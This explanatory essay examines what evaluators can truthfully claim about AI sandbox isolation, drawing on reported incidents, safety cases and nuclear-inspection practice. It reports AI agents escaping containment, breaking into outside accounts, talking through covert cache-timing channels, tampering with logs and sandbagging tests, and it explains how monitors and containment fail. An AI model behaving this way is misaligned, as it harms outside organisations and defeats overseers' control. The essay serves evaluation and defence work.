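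The rules also require evaluators to have the model under test look for flaws in the sandbox before the evaluation, under close human supervision, and to monitor continuously during it. Anthropic does something similar with its own systems by having unreleased models try to escape from its virtual machines, according to ITPro. Together, the rules cover all four links of the chain. But the monitoring rule does not require evaluators to measure how much their monitoring misses, which is the purpose of planted leaks.

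OpenAI announced in August that it was investing in automated tests in which its own models would continuously attack the boundaries of its research environments. It is also adding "automated probers", which regularly check whether controls still work. After the crossing on 20 September, it paused its frontier training and had teams of agents, running on its most capable hacking models, look for weaknesses.

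OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes what the agents found after OpenAI had replaced the live internet with stored web pages for training and most evaluations. OpenAI had kept a few outside connections for measurements, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying that the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services", which gave them limited forms of internet access. Some of these services existed to record what was happening, which fits Gligor's warning about monitoring code.

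The agents also escaped from virtual machines and discovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. They could send each other messages by altering the contents of a processor's cache, its small fast memory, and timing how long data took to load. This is a covert channel of the kind Lampson described in 1973. One ordinary run in September had exposed one misconfiguration, whereas the deliberate attempts exposed many weaknesses within weeks.

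OpenAI's summary of the exercise, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), says the agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This claim is much narrower than "no route", because it allows for difficult routes and for easy ones on which the monitors would catch an agent. The tests could support this claim, but not the claim that the sandbox was sealed. Even the narrower claim relies on the monitors, which might not detect a route that the testing agents never found.

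According to Diario TI, the agents worked on isolated copies of OpenAI's infrastructure and received its code and configuration details. This gave them an advantage over an agent that has to find these details itself, and using copies protected outsiders. However, the results apply only to the copies, so even perfect testers would have missed a setting that somebody changed on the live system after it was copied. Outside evaluators have also cautioned that they have not verified all of OpenAI's repairs.

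OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October. It has since made large-scale testing of this kind part of its safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It still runs these tests, though its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the Hugging Face incident that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone.

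AISI had a different problem to fix, because its agents had misused internet access that it had granted them and its isolation had not failed. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI had wanted the agents to have the tools of a real attacker. A connection test would only have confirmed that the access worked. In July, AISI had published an exercise in which frontier models searched its research platform for misconfigurations, but no such search could have prevented the incident.

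On 1 October, AISI reported that it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations in real time, and reassessed how it designs its evaluations and their environments. It had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and could now resume most of its work. The new monitoring has to detect forbidden uses of a permitted route, which is harder than detecting traffic where there should be none. An evaluator can still test it with a positive control, such as a script in the sandbox that makes a harmless "attack" on a website she owns but has not listed as a target.

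### Testers weaker than the model

Developers often evaluate a model because it may be better at hacking than anything they have tested before. Such a model might escape from a sandbox that human testers or an older model failed to escape. Their failure is therefore weaker evidence that the sandbox will hold the models that evaluators worry about most.

The usual approach is to use models as testers. Under Anthropic's rules, the model under test does the testing itself, so the tester has the same abilities as the model it stands in for. OpenAI uses teams of its strongest models, which also covers cases where agents succeed together after failing individually.

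A model may not try as hard in the test as it would later. Its safety training may hold it back when someone asks it to attack a boundary, or it may underperform on purpose (sandbagging). Evaluators cannot rely on asking the model whether it did its best. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, but a method that finds none may have missed it, so the method needs a positive control too. One option is to hide a weakness in the test sandbox that a model of this ability should be able to find. If the model misses it, the evaluator should not put much trust in its other failures. If the model finds it, it was trying at that point, though perhaps not throughout.

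The test also needs a safe place to run, because the evaluator is asking a capable model to attack a sandbox that may not contain it. Human supervision lowers the risk, and so does using an isolated copy, but the copy has its own boundary, which she has to trust before the test begins. Disconnecting the cables of a small test system is one way to avoid depending on the software she is testing.

A tester with the same abilities as the model under test will probably overlook the same escape routes. This does little harm if the evaluator claims only that this model could not get out, because the model will not use a route it cannot find. It matters a great deal if she claims that the sandbox is sealed, because her next model may find a route that both missed. She has to repeat the attempts with that model before she relies on the sandbox to hold it.

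## What an evaluator can truthfully claim, and when it is enough

The evaluator wanted to write that "the environment was isolated". Her evidence does not support that sentence, but it does support a longer statement. In this version, the dates and some of the checks are invented:

> From 1 June to 20 July 2026, we ran model M on 1,000 cyber tasks in a container whose configuration we publish with its checksum. We permitted connections only to the harness and one package mirror, and we found no other permitted destination when we read the network settings in full. Before each run, a program inside the sandbox tried to contact an outside server and failed. The same program succeeded on a connected machine. Under supervision, model M tried 11 times to get out through the mirror or the container software and failed each time. We did not examine signals through shared hardware. We planted leaks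 in 50 further runs, and our reviewers identified 48 of them, including 8 of the 10 that went through the mirror. They identified no leaks in the original 1,000 runs. We assume that the harness passed on only what we intended and that nobody altered the logs.

Unlike the word "isolated", this statement gives a critic something specific to dispute. She might object that 8 out of 10 is a poor result for the mirror, or ask who supervised the attempts. If somebody later found that the sandbox leaks through a shared processor, the original sentence would be refuted, but this statement would still be true, because the evaluator said that she had not examined that route.

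The evaluator can add that she puts the probability of an open route at about 7%, as long as she says this figure depends on her prior and her guess at the undetectable share. If she has room for only one sentence, she could write, "In 1,000 runs, reviewers who identified 48 of 50 planted leaks recognised no crossing."

A standard scale would shorten the description of the configuration. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, recommends a scheme from March 2026 that divides a sandbox into seven layers, including the network boundary and the handling of passwords. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4. A rule that the program inside can ignore scores 1, a rule that only an operator can change scores 2, and a rule that the kernel enforces irreversibly scores 3. Two evaluators who both report "no network access"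 could learn from their scores that one of them had relied on the agent's cooperation. But the score only describes how a rule is enforced, so a firewall that scores 2 may still have the wrong address on its list.

### What "no evidence that" leaves out

Someone who has never looked for a leak can truthfully say that there is no evidence of one, and so can someone who has searched every record and found nothing. As with quiet runs, the likelihood ratio differs. If a search never raises a false alarm and would find evidence of a real leak 95% of the time, finding nothing is 20 times as likely if there was no leak as if there was one. The ratio is 2 for a search that would find evidence half the time, and 1 for no search. To judge how strong a claim of "no evidence" is, a reader has to know what the investigators searched, whether those records would have shown a leak, and who looked.

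OpenAI used such phrases several times in its August report on the Hugging Face incident. There is no reason to think the statements are false, but two of them show how much the answers can differ.

One concerns an attack on OpenAI's own systems. Agents had replaced a trusted container image in an internal store with one they controlled, so a later run that loaded it would have executed the agents' code. OpenAI confirmed the replacement but "found no evidence that another workload pulled or executed the substituted image". The passage does not specify which records its investigators searched. Normally the store would record the download, and the machine that loaded the image would record starting it. The agent was also trying to get a particular target to load the image, which would have let it complete its task, so a success would probably have shown up in its transcript too. An investigator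 with all of these records would very likely notice the event. The store's records are the least reliable, because agents had administrator-level control of the store at times. OpenAI conducted the investigation and engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. The independent review by METR and Redwood Research did not cover this attack.

The other statement concerns a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. Agents found a leaked password for a customer's account there and used the account to store files. OpenAI's investigation "has not identified evidence" that they affected the company's data or systems beyond that account. OpenAI could examine the files in the account and its own records of what the agents had sent. But Organization 1 has the best records of what happened inside the company, and OpenAI does not say in the passage whether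 Organization 1 searched them. An agent with a valid password can also look like an ordinary customer.

OpenAI had better evidence about Modal, a cloud company whose customer's application the agents had exploited. OpenAI quotes Modal's confirmation that its platform and isolation "were not compromised in any way". Modal has a reputation to protect, but it also has the relevant records, so its confirmation provides evidence that OpenAI could not have found in its own files.

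A statement of this kind also needs a date. OpenAI writes that when its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, there was "at the time" no indication of a link to the Hugging Face break-in. It found evidence of a link the next day, but the earlier statement remains true because it covers only what people knew on 19 July.

An evaluator can usually replace the phrase with a description of the search. An invented example for the container image is "We searched the start-up records of every machine from 9 to 20 July and found no use of the substituted image."

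### How nuclear inspectors word their conclusions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, so it has to judge a negative claim about a whole country. Its annual Safeguards Statement separates what inspectors found from what the IAEA concludes, and the conclusion depends on what the inspectors had the right to examine.

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a country declares its nuclear material and inspectors check the declaration, for instance by measuring the material and installing cameras. If the country has accepted only this agreement and the IAEA finds no indication that anyone diverted declared material, the IAEA concludes that "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". This conclusion does not cover material the country may have hidden.

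Many countries have also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider rights. Once the IAEA has completed a broader evaluation of such a country, it can report that it also found no indication of undeclared material or activities. On this basis it concludes that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", not only the declared material.

After the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors discovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, where they had been checking declared nuclear material for years. Some of the work had taken place at a site they visited regularly. Their checks had been reasonable evidence about the declared material but revealed very little about what Iraq had not declared.

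The IAEA approved the model for the additional protocol in 1997. A country that accepts it has to declare much more, including its uranium mines, the buildings on its nuclear sites, and research on making nuclear fuel, even if it involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already inspecting the site. They can also wipe surfaces and have a laboratory look for particles that secret work would have left behind.

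These rights do not automatically lead to the stronger conclusion. If a country has accepted the protocol but the IAEA has not finished its evaluation, the IAEA draws a conclusion only about declared material and states that its work on undeclared material is continuing, even if its inspectors have found nothing wrong so far. It reconsiders its conclusions every year.

An outside assessor of a sandbox could follow the same practice. If the developer shows her only the logs of approved connections, she can draw conclusions only about those connections. To say anything about other routes, she needs the right to inspect the host machine, the harness and any services the sandbox can reach, including a supplier's. She also needs to choose which periods and transcripts to examine. METR and Redwood Research reviewed a period OpenAI had chosen, so their silence about other periods is not evidence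 that nothing happened then.

Nuclear inspectors have two advantages over the evaluator. Work with uranium tends to leave particles behind, whereas a signal sent through a processor's timing may leave no trace. The IAEA also plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might make a bomb (8 kilograms for plutonium), but a leak has no comparable minimum size. Even so, the IAEA's stronger conclusion is a judgement from evidence, not a proof.

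### The burden of proof

The burden of proof should be on the developer, who decides how to build the sandbox, holds the records and benefits from the test. The people whose servers an agent might attack cannot check the sandbox and usually do not know that the test is taking place. If they had to prove that a sandbox leaks before anybody fixed it, a developer could call the sandbox safe whenever its leaks went unnoticed.

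A developer cannot show by observation that a sandbox is sealed, and a critic can always ask for one more precaution, as Herley pointed out. So the developer and its critics need to agree beforehand on a standard that evidence can meet, such as a maximum probability of serious harm.

A safety case sets out how the developer claims to have met the standard. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In sketches of safety cases for its own models, Anthropic aims for a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that bounds the probability of catastrophe, because it considers a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments", so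 a developer should expect people to challenge them.

For the evaluator's sandbox, the main claim might be that running model M on these tasks has less than a 1% chance of seriously harming an outsider. She could support it with three smaller claims: M is unlikely to get out, her monitoring would probably notice if it did, and the run would then stop before M did much damage. Her 11 failed attempts support the first, and her planted leaks support the second. If she has never tested whether an alarm stops a run, a critic can see at once that the third has no evidence.

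Singh and colleagues propose a weakest-link rule for combining such evidence. When a claim depends on several points, strong evidence on one does not make up for missing evidence on another. Under this rule, a thousand failed connection tests would not help support a claim about signals through hardware. The evaluator would have to examine the hardware or drop it from the claim.

They also argue that a sandbox is valuable only "when its boundary makes the resulting evidence interpretable". If the evaluator does not know whether an agent could look up the answers, she cannot tell whether its score measures skill at hacking. A vague description of the boundary therefore weakens the evidence about both the model and the sandbox.

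### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, eight days after an agent had slipped past its internet restrictions, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new levels of AI capability bring new and complex behaviour.

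For containment, the guidelines recommend repeatedly attacking the sandbox, the research infrastructure and the outer security perimeter, using versions of the model from the training runs. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should also attack every service the model could access, such as a cache of internet pages. They should store transcripts in a form that nobody can alter. This would help protect the evidence from agents like those in the Hugging Face incident, which sometimes tried to tamper with their message logs, but it would not help if an agent falsified an entry before the system stored it.

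Several senior people would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that the managers in charge of a run would also be accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

In June, OpenAI staff who traced an alert to a running evaluation advised that there was no need to stop it. Under the rule in OpenAI's August report, teams that receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, so they should stop if they are unsure. But people still have to follow the rule promptly, and on 20 September staff took about two and a half hours to cancel the run by hand.

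The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the proposal as far better than current practice but worries about what he calls its "enumeration pattern". A safety case that lists the remaining risks can leave one out, just as a list of escape routes can. He would also like developers to treat an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. That would help with sandboxes, because a model that makes one blocked attempt may make another that succeeds.

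### When a 7% chance is acceptable

A safety case can tell the evaluator how likely a leak is, but she also has to decide whether to run the test. That depends on what the model might do with an open route and on what she loses by waiting. Suppose she can run a test now or spend a month improving the sandbox. She should run it now only if

p × h × L < C

where p is the probability of an open route, h is the chance that the model harms somebody through the route if it is open, L is the size of that harm, and C is the cost of waiting. For simplicity, assume that the improved sandbox would have no leak. All the figures in this table are invented, except that the 7% comes from her earlier calculation.

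| | Spreadsheet test | Hacking test without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an open route | 7% | 7% |
| Chance of harm if a route is open | 1% | 50% |
| Size of the harm | $20,000 | $10 million |
| Expected harm | $14 | $350,000 |
| Cost of waiting | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Decision | Run now | Wait |

The evaluator believes the same thing about the sandbox in both columns. She could run the spreadsheet test even if she knew a route was open, because the expected harm would still be only $200. For the hacking test, the probability of an open route would have to be below 1%, so even the 2.4% she reached with planted leaks and a new monitor would be too high.

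She can also change the decision without learning more about the boundary. If an automatic stop limited the harm from the hacking test to $1 million, the expected harm would fall to $35,000 and she could run the test, but she would need evidence that the stop works.

The calculation is only as reliable as the figure for harm, which is often the hardest to estimate. Suppose that one in a thousand harmful escapes caused $100 billion in damage. That possibility alone would add $3.5 million to the expected harm of the hacking test, ten times the $350,000 in the table. An evaluator who doesn't know how bad the worst case could be should not treat the table's figure as a cautious estimate.

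The result also changes if she counts only her employer's losses. If the company expected to pay for a tenth of the damage, its expected loss from the hacking test would be $35,000, which is less than the cost of waiting. The company would then gain by running a test that does more harm than good overall. This is another reason not to leave the standard of proof to the developer alone.

### Demanding more proof

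Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new, stricter requirements took substantial engineering work and significantly delayed frontier research. In August, many of its workloads had still not moved to more secure environments. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work, which suggests that the delays had affected that work too.

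Physical measures would slow evaluators down further. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told CNN that companies should isolate the models they test more aggressively. She suggested that this might mean flying engineers to a data centre to plug into the network there, instead of working through the cloud (Gold, 2026, *What went wrong*). Stricter isolation can also make a test less realistic. AISI gave its agents internet access because real attackers have it, and an evaluator who removes it may underestimate what a model can do.

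The importance of the delay depends on whether the model's release waits for the test. If the developer releases the model anyway, a strict rule for sandboxes could leave the public with a model that nobody has tested properly. If the release waits, the public is not exposed to the untested model, but the developer loses revenue and people wait longer for any benefits the model brings. A rule that makes testing harder should therefore also prevent developers from skipping the test.

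Waiting is harder for a developer whose competitors carry on. In November, OpenAI proposed that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September as a reason for common standards. OpenAI also has an interest in rules that slow its rivals, but the argument is sound, because caution puts each company at less of a disadvantage if everybody has to meet the same standard.

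Others bear the risk without having agreed to it. Gold points out that biologists who experiment on dangerous viruses work under strict regulations to prevent escapes, while no such rules exist for AI agents. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, argues that a company should train its models this way only if it can guarantee that they will not interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure. He considers any difficulty in giving that guarantee to be the company's problem.

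Taken literally, Heelan's condition would rule out most training and testing on connected machines, since nobody can prove that a large software sandbox has no flaw. Thezvi would accept some expected damage if the developer can easily afford to pay for it and does pay, but he thinks the case is very different if the damage could be catastrophic. This distinction is workable for sandboxes. A bounded claim and a promise of compensation may be enough when a test's worst plausible outcome is a broken website. If the test could disrupt a hospital or a power grid, compensation would not repair the harm, so the developer should disconnect the machines or not run the test.

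Compensation also works only if somebody notices the damage. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had detected nothing, so they could not have asked for payment before Anthropic searched its own transcripts. A company that has to pay for every crossing it discovers has a financial reason not to search hard. A rule that requires developers to compensate must therefore also require them to search, and somebody other than the developer has to check how well it searched.
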